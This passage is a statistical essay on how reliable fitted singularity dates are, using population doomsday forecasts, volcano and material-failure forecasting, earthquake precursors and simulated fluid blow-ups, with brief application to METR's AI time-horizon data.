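The method is more promising for METR's data, because the 80 task families can serve as blocks. The analyst would draw one set of families, recompute every model's horizon from that set, refit the growth curve and record t_s, then repeat this many times. Errors that shift all the horizons together would largely cancel, while errors in the longest tasks would move the newest horizons together and widen the range of dates. Resampling wouldn't correct errors that affect every family, such as a general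 tendency to overestimate long tasks.

To account for process noise, the analyst can simulate the growth process, as Roodman did. The analyst estimates the growth law and the size of the shocks, runs many possible futures, and records when each one blows up. Each run should use different values of the constants, drawn from their estimated distribution.

Twenty yearly observations give 19 steps, enough to estimate the size of ordinary independent shocks to within about 16%. They are unlikely to include a world war or an industrial revolution, so the simulation will contain such events only if the analyst adds them. Measurement error also makes growth look more erratic than it was. If y is 5% too high one year and correct the next, measured growth will be too high in the first year and too low in the second. Separating measurement error from real shocks requires either a long series or independent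 evidence of how accurate the measurements are.

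## The 2026 population forecast and its successors

The date in the 1960 paper, 13 November 2026, passed with about 8.3 billion people alive. Von Foerster and colleagues, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, had found 24 estimates of world population in the literature, running from the time of Christ to 1958. They left out figures that seemed only to repeat another source. According to a note at the end of the paper, they also left 1958 out of the calculations.

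Least squares gave them three constants for the curve y = k/(t_s − t)^q:

| Constant | Estimate | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| t_s | 2026.87 | ±5.50 years |
| k | 1.79 × 10¹¹ | ±0.14 × 10¹¹ |
| q | 0.990 | ±0.009 |

The root mean square deviation of the estimates from this curve was about 7%. The paper doesn't give the margins' confidence level or specify whether the fit used population or its logarithm.

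The margin on the exponent is tiny because the record is long. Over nearly 2,000 years, the time remaining until t_s fell by a factor of 29, compared with less than 3 in the 20-point example, and a range that wide lets the fit distinguish the effect of the exponent from that of the date fairly well. But this relies on the oldest population figures, which are the least reliable. The curve gives 95 million people for AD 0. If 24 points had a typical deviation of 7%, no single point could have been much more than a third away from the curve, so the paper's own figure for that time must have been below about 145 million.

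Later estimates of the ancient population are much higher. Johansen and Sornette (2013), in *The End of the Growth Era?*, put the population of 2,000 years ago at about 300 million. A curve with the same t_s that passes through 300 million in AD 0 and 3 billion in 1960 has an exponent of about 0.67, which is lower than 0.990 by 35 times the printed margin. The margin measures scatter around the curve, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the ancient figures might all be too low.

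### Friday the 13th

The fraction 0.87 of a year is about 317 days, and the 317th day of 2026 was Friday 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. Yakovenko calls the choice of date a joke, and Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) also treats the forecast as partly a joke.

Two decimal places narrow the date to less than four days, while the printed margin is about 2,000 days on each side. Only one Friday 13 November falls within that margin. Small decisions about the data, such as leaving out 1958, could easily have moved t_s by months, so it wouldn't have been hard to arrive at a convenient fraction of a year, though nothing in the paper shows that anyone did this.

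### What Charlemagne could have known

To show how reliable the date was, the paper claimed that past rulers could have predicted t_s from the formula and the population evidence of their own time: Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. It put the error by 1960 at about 10 years. The table compares these errors with the time then remaining until t_s, using a representative year for each ruler.

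| Forecaster | Year | Claimed error | Time remaining | Error as a share of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charlemagne | 800 | 300 years | 1,227 years | 24% |
| Elizabeth I | 1600 | 110 years | 427 years | 26% |
| Napoleon | 1804 | 30 years | 223 years | 13% |
| The 1960 paper | 1960 | 10 years | 67 years | 15% |

The error shrinks by a factor of 30, but the remaining time shrinks by a factor of 18, so most of the apparent progress occurs because the error usually scales with the remaining time. As a share of that time, the error falls only from about a quarter to about a seventh.

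The claim about Napoleon is roughly right. World population reached 1 billion in 1804, according to Johansen and Sornette, and putting that into the 1960 formula gives a t_s of 1993, which is 34 years early. The claim about Charlemagne is much less believable. Even with k and q known, estimating the remaining time to within 24% requires a world population figure accurate to about 24%, and even modern historians can't estimate the population in 800 that accurately.

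These rulers also could not have known k and q, which came from a fit that included the 19th and 20th centuries. Yakovenko's fit to the data before 1700 follows a slower growth law, with a singularity in the year 3130. An Elizabethan forecaster with perfect records and the right kind of curve would probably have been wrong by about 1,100 years, because growth sped up sharply around 1700. Yakovenko attributes that change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

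The 300, 110 and 30 years are distances from the paper's own estimate of t_s, since no event had happened to measure from. They show that the historical figures lie near one curve, which the 7% deviation had already shown.

Von Foerster and colleagues also reassured readers that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond the last observation, comparing the 69 years after 1958 with the 1,958 years before it. But measured in doublings, almost all of the curve was extrapolation, because the fitted population doubles fewer than five times between AD 0 and 1958 and infinitely many times in the next 69 years.

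### How long the forecast looked good

The formula gives 5.0 billion people for the start of 1990, 6.9 billion for 2000 and 26.6 billion for 2020. The real figures were about 5.3, 6.1 and 7.8 billion. One day before t_s, the formula gives about 60 trillion people, or roughly two square metres of land each. The paper predicted that our great-great-grandchildren would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve.

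The forecast did well for several decades before it failed. In the next table, the dates of the first six milestones come from Johansen and Sornette, and the 2023 population comes from Yakovenko. The last column shows the t_s calculated from each row's population alone, using the values of k and q from 1960.

| Population | Year reached | Year on the 1960 curve | Implied t_s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
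| 1 billion | 1804 | 1838 | 1993 |
| 2 billion | 1927 | 1933 | 2021 |
| 3 billion | 1960 | 1964 | 2022 |
| 4 billion | 1974 | 1980 | 2021 |
| 5 billion | 1987 | 1989 | 2024 |
| 6 billion | 1999 | 1996 | 2030 |
| 8.06 billion | 2023 | 2003 | 2046 |

The paper drew objections at once. In March 1961 *Science* printed a letter from Robertson, Bond and Cronkite and others from Hutton, Howland and Shinbrot, along with a reply from von Foerster and colleagues. The exchange continued into 1962. Part of the disagreement was about method. Demographers work from birth and death rates, while the three engineers treated people's ability to communicate, and so to enlarge their resources, as a cause of growth.

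For the next quarter of a century, the population figures seemed to support the engineers' forecast. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists two later notes in *Science*, James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" of 1975 and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" of 1987. Both titles fit the table, since population reached four billion about six years earlier than the curve predicted and five billion about two years earlier. The physicist Fowler (1983), in *Binary Population Growth Processes*, still described world population with an equation in which growth depends on the square of the number of people. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway between the forecast and the date it predicted.

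Population growth fell below the rate the curve required long before population itself fell below the curve. Between 1960 and 1974, population grew by an average of 2.1% a year, faster than the curve's 1.7%. From 1974 to 1987 it grew by 1.7% a year while the curve required 2.1%, and from 1987 to 1999 by 1.5% while the curve required 3.0%. Population had been losing ground to the curve for years when the 1987 note called it ahead of schedule. It was still ahead because it had built a lead of about 12% by the mid-1970s, which lasted until the early 1990s.

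The problem took even longer to appear in the implied date. When world population reached six billion in October 1999, nearly 30 years after the growth rate peaked, the recalculated t_s was 2030, still within the forecast's published margin of error. Someone who checked the forecast only by recalculating its date would have found nothing wrong.

The forecast is too high even at the late end of its margin. If we move t_s to 2032.37 and keep the other constants, the formula gives 14.8 billion people for 2020, almost twice the real number. Matching the population of 2023 requires a t_s of 2046, and that date will keep moving later as long as the population grows more slowly than the formula predicts.

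### A later date with a different curve

In 2001 Johansen and Sornette forecast a singularity in 2052 ± 10, a range that begins about ten years after the 1960 forecast's range ends. The two ranges don't overlap even if we treat the 1960 margin of ±5.50 years as one standard error and double it.

Johansen and Sornette fitted a different curve to the UN's population figures. They added oscillations to a power law that speed up towards t_s, like those in the financial bubble model, which raised the number of fitted constants from four to seven. The oscillations reduced the typical misfit by nearly a factor of four, but the data sets had only 15 to 19 points. As they point out, the population figures for past centuries also come from other people's statistical models, so a close fit partly shows that one smooth curve can follow another.

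The ±10 came from refitting the curve to altered versions of the data. These are the best dates for the versions that start in AD 0:

| Data end in | Best t_s | Years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| October 1999 | 2062 | 62 |

Three more versions ended in 1998 but started in 1000, 1250 and 1500, and gave 2053, 2059 and 2058. Seven of the eight dates lie between 2043 and 2062, hence the estimate of 2052 ± 10. Johansen and Sornette left out the 2034 result because it disagreed with the others. Including it would have given 2048 ± 14. *The End of the Growth Era?*, a shorter account whose data also stop in 1999, used only five of the versions, all ending in 1998 or 1999, and reported 2058 ± 5.

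So the width of the range depended on which points they chose to remove. Dropping the oldest figures hardly changed the date, while dropping the newest moved it by up to 22 years. Adding one new figure, a population of six billion in October 1999, made the date six years later. As with the bubble forecasts, the spread of fits to overlapping data isn't a standard error or a confidence interval.

The last column of the table is more worrying than the width of the interval. Thirty years of extra data moved the estimated singularity date 28 years later, so it stayed about 60 years away, as happens when a hyperbola is fitted to exponential growth. If population had been heading for a singularity in 2052, the remaining time should have fallen from 82 years to 52.

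The range also leaves out some of Johansen and Sornette's fits. The same seven-constant curve had a second solution, at 2079. Without the oscillations, the power law gave 2078 in the longer paper and 2095 in the shorter one.

Some of their confidence came from the stock market. Fitting a version of the Dow Jones index extended back to 1790 gave 2053, very close to the population date. But the index curve had many possible solutions, and they kept only the five that passed their checks, some of which came from earlier work on crashes. These gave dates of 2053, 2046, 2067, 2009 and 2007. The best two, 2053 and 2046, had misfits of 0.23582 and 0.23584, so there was almost no statistical reason to prefer one to the other.

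Both forecasts can be checked before 2052. On the index curve, the Dow would have reached 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018 to 2020. It first closed above 36,000 in late 2021 and above 40,000 in 2024, which is quite close for a stock market forecast made 20 years ahead. The population forecast was much less accurate. If its oscillations are ignored, the best-fitting curve would have risen from 6 billion people in 1999 to about 11 billion by 2020, some 3 billion too many.

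Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had been slowing since 1970 but argued that this was compatible with a singularity, because friction and the finite size of real systems always round off a divergence. Their example was a coin spinning on a table, which rattles faster and faster until friction suddenly stops it. They took the slowdown as a sign that humanity was entering the transition, and added that 1970 was only about 80 years before the predicted date, or 4% of the whole record.

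This defence makes the ±10 hard to interpret. If the transition had already begun by 1970, it is at least 80 years wide, and a ten-year margin on its centre gives little information about when anything will happen. The defence also makes the theory very hard to refute, since faster growth would count as the approach to the singularity and slower growth as its rounding. The coin is also a poor comparison, because its motion keeps accelerating until just before it stops.

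### From a singularity to a peak

Yakovenko's 2025 refit, with data up to 2023 and a t_s of 2030, turns the singularity into a peak, after which population falls. Close to t_s, the fitted curve is

y = k/√((t_s − t)² + w²),

where w is a new constant. Long before t_s, w makes almost no difference and the curve is an ordinary hyperbola. At t_s, the first term under the root is zero and y reaches its peak of k/w. Yakovenko estimates w as 32 years and the peak as 8.23 billion people.

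The 32 years are the half-width of the peak, not a margin of error. On the curve, population is 5.82 billion in both 1998 and 2062, 32 years before and after the peak. Yakovenko gives no margin of error for 2030 itself. The rapid fall after 2030 comes entirely from the formula's symmetry, since there are no data from after the peak.

The date also depends on how the formula rounds off the singularity. Without the rounding, the fitted curve would give about 8.5 billion people for 2000, 40% too many. Rounding always lowers the curve, so the unrounded curve must lie above the data, and Yakovenko acknowledges that this makes t_s relatively early. Dates of 2040 and 2050 fit the data up to 2000 fairly well but can't fit the later data with this kind of rounding.

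The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier rounded off the curve for the number of people added each year instead of the curve for the population itself. The resulting population curve levels off instead of falling, and its t_s is the moment of fastest growth, which Kapitza put at 2007 and later at 2000. Yakovenko rejects this version because a straight line on the reciprocal plot reaches zero in 2030, not 2000 or 2007. However, the position of that line depends partly on Yakovenko's choice of rounding, which weakens the objection.

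Yakovenko suggests that the hyperbola should fail at about this time because population can't keep accelerating once its growth time is shorter than a human life. The growth time is how long population would take to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) at its current rate. On a simple hyperbola, it equals the time remaining until the singularity, so it eventually becomes that short. On the rounded curve, it never falls below 64 years, which is similar to a life span. The explanation is plausible, but Yakovenko noticed the match after fitting the curve, and a life span is too vague to fix the date of a peak to within a few years.

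Yakovenko also predicts that annual carbon dioxide emissions will peak in 2030. The emissions fit uses the date from the population fit, so this prediction isn't a second estimate of t_s.

Yakovenko supports an exponent of 1 by saying that Johansen and Sornette found exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 for world population with t_s fixed at 2030, 2040 and 2050. These numbers almost certainly belong to a world stock index. They appear in a table of financial indices, in rows labelled "World" that start at 2040, and Johansen and Sornette contrast that table's exponents of about 1 with the 1.9 they found for population.

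The mistake makes little difference. A power law that passes through 1 billion people in 1804 and 6 billion in October 1999 has an exponent of 0.89 if t_s is 2030, 1.01 if it is 2040 and 1.13 if it is 2050. Exponents close to 1 therefore fit the last two centuries with any of the three dates. Moving the date by a decade changes the exponent by only about 0.12, and population figures from the early 19th century aren't accurate enough to detect a difference that small.

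Population data already conflict with the peak forecast. The fitted curve predicts growth of about 0.3% a year in late 2026, but the actual rate is above 0.8%. Population, at roughly 8.3 billion, has also passed the curve's maximum more than three years before the predicted peak. The UN's 2024 projections put the peak in the mid-2080s.

Yakovenko argues that the UN has been moving its date for the peak earlier, and that a delay of a decade or two beyond 2030 would be tiny on the scale of human history. That is true, but a 20-year delay would be four times as long as the time between the paper and its predicted peak. Yakovenko's *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions* lists talks on the subject scheduled as late as August 2026.

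### "If it grows as it has grown"

The best defence of the 1960 forecast is that it was conditional. According to its subtitle, population will approach infinity on the forecast date "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". TIME listed further conditions at the time, including no nuclear war, a cooperative world society and an unlimited food supply. Demographers call a conditional statement like this a projection, and reserve "forecast" for a statement about what is most likely to happen. Von Foerster and colleagues put this distinction in the title of their 1962 reply.

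The paper was plainly meant to help prevent the growth its forecast assumed. It called for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population constant, and calculated that this would require halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. Average family size has since fallen to about that level, mostly without the taxes and laws that people were proposing in 1960. If we read the paper as a warning, the last 66 years don't count against it.

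However, a purely conditional statement needs no margin of error for future events. A hyperbola with these constants goes to infinity in 2026.87 whatever the population does, so no census after 1960 could have refuted or confirmed that statement. The people who found population "on target" or "ahead of schedule" were treating the statement as a forecast.

The paper itself invited this by stating, without any condition, that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years". It also concludes "with considerable confidence" that technology, having kept up with population for over 100 generations, would do so for at least three more. At the paper's own rate of about 20 years per generation, that period ran to 2020. The growth law failed, but the prediction about technology has held up well, because population growth slowed through smaller families and not through mass starvation.

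A wider margin would not have allowed for slower growth with no singularity, because even 2026.87 ± 50 years contains only dates on which population becomes infinite. The paper would have needed a separate probability that the growth law would stop holding before t_s, and it could not have derived one from 24 population estimates that all lay near one curve. Roodman's model of world output allows for random shocks but also lacks such a probability.

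Von Foerster and colleagues did accept that their law had limits when extended into the past. It puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before any estimate of when the universe began. They treated this as a joke and explained that the law assumes people can communicate, an assumption that stops making sense in the distant past.

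## Tests where the true time is known

World population offers a single test of a fitted date, and that test took 66 years. Volcanoes erupt, hillsides collapse and laboratory samples break much more often, so researchers in those fields can fit the same kind of curve repeatedly and compare each t_s with the actual time of the event.

### The failure forecast method

As rock or metal weakens under stress, small cracks often form at an increasing rate. The failure forecast method describes the increase with the familiar curve:

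event rate = k/(t_s − t)^q.

An event can be a small earthquake under a volcano or a faint crack that a sensor picks up in the laboratory. The rate of events becomes infinite at t_s, which forecasters take as the start of the eruption or the moment of collapse. O'Dowd, Madarshahian and colleagues trace the idea to Fukuzono's work on landslides, which used the inverse of the rate of ground strain (*A probabilistic estimation approach for the failure forecast method using Bayesian inference*, 2021). Voight developed this into a general method in 1988 and applied it to eruptions.

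The simplest form of the method is the same reciprocal plot. The forecaster divides the record into equal intervals, counts the events in each, plots the reciprocal of each count, and extends a straight line through the points to zero.

### Counted events

Ordinary least squares works badly on this plot because it gives every point equal weight, although some are much less precise than others. If independent events arrive at an average of m per interval, the count has a standard deviation of √m, and its reciprocal has a standard deviation of roughly m^(−3/2). The latter is 0.125 when m is 4 and 0.001 when m is 100, a 125-fold difference.

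The reciprocals are also biased. When m is 4, the average of one over the count is 0.33 instead of 0.25, because an occasional count of 1 or 2 has a large reciprocal. An interval with no events has no reciprocal, so the analyst has to drop it or merge it with another. When m is 100, the bias is only about 1%. The early end of the line is therefore too high and the late end is about right, which makes the line too steep and the date too early. This probably helps explain why the straight line gave dates in the past for Etna.

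A Poisson likelihood avoids the reciprocal. With λ(t) for the event rate and t_i for the times of the events, it is

ln L = Σ ln λ(t_i) − ∫ λ(t) dt.

The sum is large when the curve is high at the times events occurred. The integral is the total number of events the curve predicts, so a curve that is high all the time scores badly. *Point process models for quasi-periodic volcanic earthquakes* (Ignatieva, Bell and Worton, 2018) reviews how the method developed. Bell and colleagues applied Poisson regression to binned counts in 2011 and used exact event times in 2013.

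The date can still be imprecise with the right error model. Suppose 300 earthquakes occur between 30 and 3 days before an eruption, at a rate that follows the simple hyperbola. With three days to go, the standard error of t_s is 0.7 days if the forecaster knows that q is 1, and 2.5 days if q has to be estimated from the data. In the second case, a 95% interval is wider than the three days left.

In 2015, Boué and colleagues developed a Bayesian version for real-time forecasting, using data from Volcán de Colima in Mexico. It attached a level of confidence to each eruption time and gave more reliable forecasts when events were sparse. They also found that a Gaussian distribution described their event rates better than a Poisson one, so the Poisson assumption needs checking too. The straight-line method didn't suit every quantity they monitored.

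The Poisson assumption fails clearly at some volcanoes. Before a large explosion at Tungurahua in Ecuador on 14 July 2013, just over 1,000 small earthquakes occurred in about 30 hours, and the gaps between them shrank from more than 10 minutes to less than 30 seconds. The earthquakes were much more regular than independent events would be. Regular events produce steadier counts, so a Poisson interval for t_s is too wide. If the gaps follow a gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 4, the counts vary only half as much as the Poisson formula implies. Aftershocks arrive in clusters, which makes a Poisson interval too narrow.

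Ignatieva and colleagues compared four distributions for the gaps between earthquakes. The inverse Gaussian fitted the record slightly better than the gamma, but the gamma gave better forecasts of the explosion. They traced the difference to missing data. In the last 200 minutes, when the data were most informative about t_s, the earthquakes came so fast that their signals overlapped, and some are probably missing from the catalogue.

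All of these Tungurahua forecasts were retrospective. Ignatieva and colleagues chose a sequence that earlier work had already shown to accelerate as a power law, because they wanted to compare statistical methods, not to evaluate the failure forecast method itself.

### When the line should bend

The straight line also assumes that q is 1. For other exponents the inverse rate is proportional to T^q, where T is the remaining time, and a line that matches its current height and slope reaches zero after a time

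T/q.

The line predicts failure after half the true remaining time when q = 2, and after 1.5 times the true remaining time when q = 2/3.

In metal fatigue, straight-line forecasts tend to be dangerous because they predict failure too late. O'Dowd and colleagues cite experiments in which the inverse growth rate of a crack curved downwards late in the metal's life, as it does when q is below 1. This curve makes the straight-line forecast consistently late, so an inspector who trusted it would leave the part in service after it should have been removed.

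Their alternative estimates the exponent along with the date. They write the growth law as dR/dt = cR^α, where R is the rate of crack growth, so that q = 1/(α − 1). They let α range from 1.5 to 2.5, so q ranges from 2 down to 2/3. They fit the logarithm of the inverse rate because the scatter is more even on that scale. They also include a "switch point" at which the growth parameters can change, because a crack may go through several stages and data from an early stage can distort a forecast made in a later one.

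For comparison, they compute a distribution for the straight-line date. This date is a ratio of two correlated normal estimates, the case Fieller solved, and its distribution has such heavy tails that it has no finite mean.

Their Bayesian prior treats every future date as equally likely, with no upper limit, so the total probability is infinite, as in the 20-point example without a cap. Close to failure, very late dates fit so badly that a sampling program is unlikely to reach them, but a cap would matter early in the record.

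### Concrete and paper

*Compressive failure as a critical transition* reports the most encouraging laboratory result. The researchers squeezed 30 cylinders of three kinds of concrete, raising the stress at a constant rate, and recorded the sound of cracks forming. The exponent was about 2/3 for every size and mixture. Because they estimated it by maximum likelihood, they avoided most of the error that a straight-line fit would have caused. They overestimated the failure stress by at most 3% on average, whereas an ordinary straight-line fit over the same range of stress overestimates it by about 20% on a noise-free curve with q = 2/3.

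However, the fits used data from 10% to 90% of the failure stress, so only a tenth of the stress remained. An error of 3% of the failure stress is nearly a third of that remaining distance, about the same relative accuracy as Charlemagne's imaginary population forecast. The researchers also chose the 90% cutoff after each sample had broken, but someone testing a new cylinder wouldn't know when the stress had reached 90%. The 3% is an average over sensors and specimens, so it is a poor guide to how far off a single forecast could be.

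Not all materials follow this curve. Some earlier compression experiments found that the event rate grew exponentially at lower porosities, and some very porous materials showed no clear trend. These samples still broke, so failure at a definite time doesn't require the event rate to head for infinity beforehand, and exponential growth doesn't rule failure out.

*Early Prediction of Creep Failure via Bayesian Inference of Evolving Barriers* (2026) shows how early a forecast can work when the tests are nearly identical. Verano-Espitia, Mäkinen and colleagues hung constant loads from 39 sheets of paper until the sheets tore. A sheet under constant load stretches quickly at first, then more slowly, then faster and faster until it fails. For this type of paper, stretching is slowest at about 83% of the sheet's lifetime.

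They replayed each test up to a series of cutoff times and made Bayesian forecasts from the data available at each cutoff. Forecasts based on stretching worked only in roughly the last 10% of the sheet's lifetime. Before that, these forecasts scored about as well as predicting that the sheet would tear immediately. In one 61-second test, a brief spike in the stretching rate at about 30 seconds made the method predict almost instant failure. The forecast recovered once the spike passed.

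A second method used the timing of the sounds from tiny fibre breaks. Its forecasts roughly matched the true lifetime after only 10% of that lifetime, long before any acceleration. The method relies on a pattern from earlier experiments rather than extrapolating a diverging curve. In those experiments, sheets whose first breaks came later tended to last longer, by an amount that follows a regular formula. The priors also included knowledge of the paper sheets and the equipment, such as an expected total of about 250 detectable events.

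Verano-Espitia and colleagues scored the forecasts by how close and how narrow they were, and with a measure that compares the entire forecast distribution with the outcome. It would also be useful to check coverage, and 39 tests are enough to do so roughly. Correct 95% intervals should miss the true time for about two of the sheets, while intervals that actually have 70% coverage would miss it for about twelve.

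### Accelerating earthquakes

A laboratory sample under a growing load always breaks eventually, but a stretch of the Earth's crust can become more active and then go quiet again, so a forecaster studying the crust also risks false alarms.

From the late 1980s, seismologists reported that moderate earthquakes had become more frequent in the years before some large ones, and fitted the increase with a power law that diverges at the main shock. Mignan (2018), in *Text Classification of the Precursory Accelerating Seismicity Corpus*, collected 101 articles on the subject from 1988 to 2018. Many explained the pattern as a critical process, in which small earthquakes trigger others in a cascade that builds up to the large one. About 58% of the 86 articles published by 2010 assumed this explanation or claimed to have demonstrated it, compared with 20% of the 15 published later.

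The two main alternatives are that the acceleration may come from stress building up on the fault that will eventually slip, in which case it might still help with forecasting, or that it may be chance. Earthquakes cluster naturally because each one can set off others, so anyone who searches enough places and periods will find some clusters that look like an approach to a singularity. Mignan attributes the chance explanation to Hardebeck and colleagues and describes the field as in an "earthquake prediction winter".

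Studies that start from large earthquakes and look backwards can't measure false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 regions have a large earthquake in the next decade, and that activity accelerates beforehand in 8 of them. Suppose ordinary clustering produces a similar acceleration in 10% of the other 990. A study of the 10 earthquakes would report a success rate of 80%. But someone who raised an alarm at every acceleration would raise 107 alarms, and 99 of them would be false.

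Researchers would have to apply one fixed rule to every region, including the quiet ones, to find the real false-alarm rate. They could also run the rule on artificial catalogues in which earthquakes trigger one another but never build up to a main shock. If the rule found as many singularities in these catalogues as in real ones, the power law would add nothing to what clustering explains.

### Forecasts made in advance

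Axial Seamount, a submarine volcano about 500 km off Oregon, has a rare record of real forecasts. It erupted in 1998, 2011 and 2015. About seven months before the 2015 eruption, researchers forecast that it would occur within a one-year window, and it did. They based the forecast on the pattern of seafloor swelling between eruptions and did not fit a singularity.

Later forecasts by this approach were unreliable because the rate of swelling kept changing. The Greek news site Newsbeast, in *Το γιγαντιαίο υποθαλάσσιο ηφαίστειο που είναι ενεργό και αναμένεται να εκραγεί*, reported that experts first thought an eruption possible by late 2025, then moved the estimate to the middle or end of 2026. One success with a one-year window was evidently not enough to show that the method was reliable.

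The volcano is now the subject of the strictest test of a singularity model so far. *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment* (Lei, Sornette and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which the researchers keep each forecast secret but publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, so that any later change can be detected. They issued twelve forecasts between 8 November 2025 and 8 November 2026 and have promised to release all of them after the next eruption, whether or not they were right. The volcano had not erupted by the time of the twelfth, so the forecasts have not yet been scored.

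The forecasts use the log-periodic curve from the financial bubble model, which Lei and Sornette had previously fitted to 109 landslides, rockbursts, glacier collapses and eruptions, all after the event. Three methods give a distribution for t_s, and the forecasters report its median and middle 50%. If the fitted exponent shows that the data are not heading for a singularity, they give no date and treat t_s only as the edge of the period for which the model gives no useful information.

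The design has some gaps. Lei and colleagues plan to define a successful forecast after they unseal the documents, although the definition could determine the result. They also allow changes to the model along the way, so the twelfth forecast may not test the same procedure as the first. One eruption will provide roughly one test, because the twelve forecasts share most of their data and will all be judged against the same outcome. If the volcano erupts in an unusual way, all twelve could miss. A range that covers the middle 50% should miss half the time anyway, so measuring its coverage would take dozens of eruptions, and Axial has had three in three decades.

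### Simulated fluids

Even with computer simulations of fluids, which have almost none of the noise in these records, researchers have announced singularities that weren't there. A simulation follows known equations, has small and measurable errors, and can often run until just before a suspected blow-up.

*Potentially Singular Solutions of the 3D Incompressible Euler Equations* (Luo and Hou, 2018) describes several predicted singularities in simulated fluids. In 1993 Kerr predicted that a flow would blow up at time 18.7, after its largest vorticity, a measure of how fast the fluid spins locally, had grown 23-fold. Hou and Li later repeated the calculation at higher resolution, matching its starting conditions as nearly as they could, and ran it to time 19 without a blow-up. Another predicted singularity, in a simulation with 180-fold growth, also appears to have come from insufficient resolution.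 By comparison, the population in von Foerster's fit grew about 30-fold between AD 0 and 1960, and the data had far larger errors.

Luo and Hou blame some false singularities on careless line fitting. Their own procedure starts with a better plot. If y = k/(t_s − t)^q, its relative growth rate is q/(t_s − t), and the reciprocal of that is

(t_s − t)/q.

This plot is a straight line for every exponent. It reaches zero at t_s, and its slope gives q, so the analyst doesn't have to assume a value for either. But the plot needs very clean data. In the 20-point example, independent errors of 5% produce an error of about 7 percentage points in each year's growth rate, while the growth rate itself is only 3% to 10%.

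The choice of data window is the other main source of trouble, because a power law may describe only the last stage before a blow-up. Luo and Hou object that most studies pick the window by hand. They end theirs when the estimated error in the vorticity passes a fixed limit, and let an automatic rule choose the start that gives the best straight line. Then they repeat everything on finer grids and accept the singularity only if

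- the end of the reliable data moves later and the predicted t_s moves earlier, until they meet at the same time;
- the start of the window settles at an earlier time, so that the power law holds over a real stretch of data;
- the exponent and the constant k also settle.

Their simulation passed. The predicted t_s fell from 0.0035070 on the coarsest grid to 0.0035056 on the three finest, and the exponent settled near 2.46. The data were reliable up to time 0.003505, when the largest vorticity had grown by a factor of 300 million. The fitted line also matched data from after the window well.

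Estimates can pass such checks and still be wrong. *Complex-time singular structure of the 1D Hou-Luo model* used a simplified version of this flow, and the fit that found the blow-up time to six digits also gave the wrong exponent. The exponent was −1.009 on the coarsest grid and −1.011 on every finer one, when it should have been −1.51. A researcher who didn't know the true value would have taken the agreement between grids as confirmation. Refining the grid couldn't correct the error, because it came from a drift in the position of the largest value.

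The fitted date was right because the data ran almost up to the blow-up. The 32 points in the fit ran from 0.083 to 0.00009 time units before the blow-up, so the remaining time fell by a factor of about 900, compared with 2.9 in the 20-point example. On the coarsest grid even the date was wrong, at 4.83 instead of 4.48.

### Applying the checks to short series

The convergence check is easy to apply to social and AI data. Successive estimates of t_s should move less and less as the record gets longer. Johansen and Sornette's population date and Roodman's median for world output both failed this check, moving later by almost as much time as the record gained. But passing would be weaker evidence than it is for a simulation, because a series of 15 or 20 points has few different windows to fit, and they overlap heavily.

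The early success with paper is much harder to transfer. It depended on sheets that had already torn, from which the researchers learned how the first few events relate to the total lifetime. There is no collection of earlier civilisations whose growth ran to completion, and no earlier AI transition. A forecaster who borrows an exponent from physics, as the time-horizon post did, is using a prior from a different kind of system.

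Better error models do carry over to singularity dates. Monthly numbers of papers about "emergent" behaviour are counts, so a Poisson likelihood would suit them better than least squares. The analyst would also have to allow for clustering, since one popular paper can set off many others, as an earthquake sets off aftershocks.

Luo and Hou's rule for ending the window, if applied to METR's time horizons, would exclude horizons above METR's 16-hour limit until METR had harder tasks, just as it would exclude the last 200 minutes from Tungurahua forecasts. The fit would then lack data from the newest models, and the interval would often have no upper bound.
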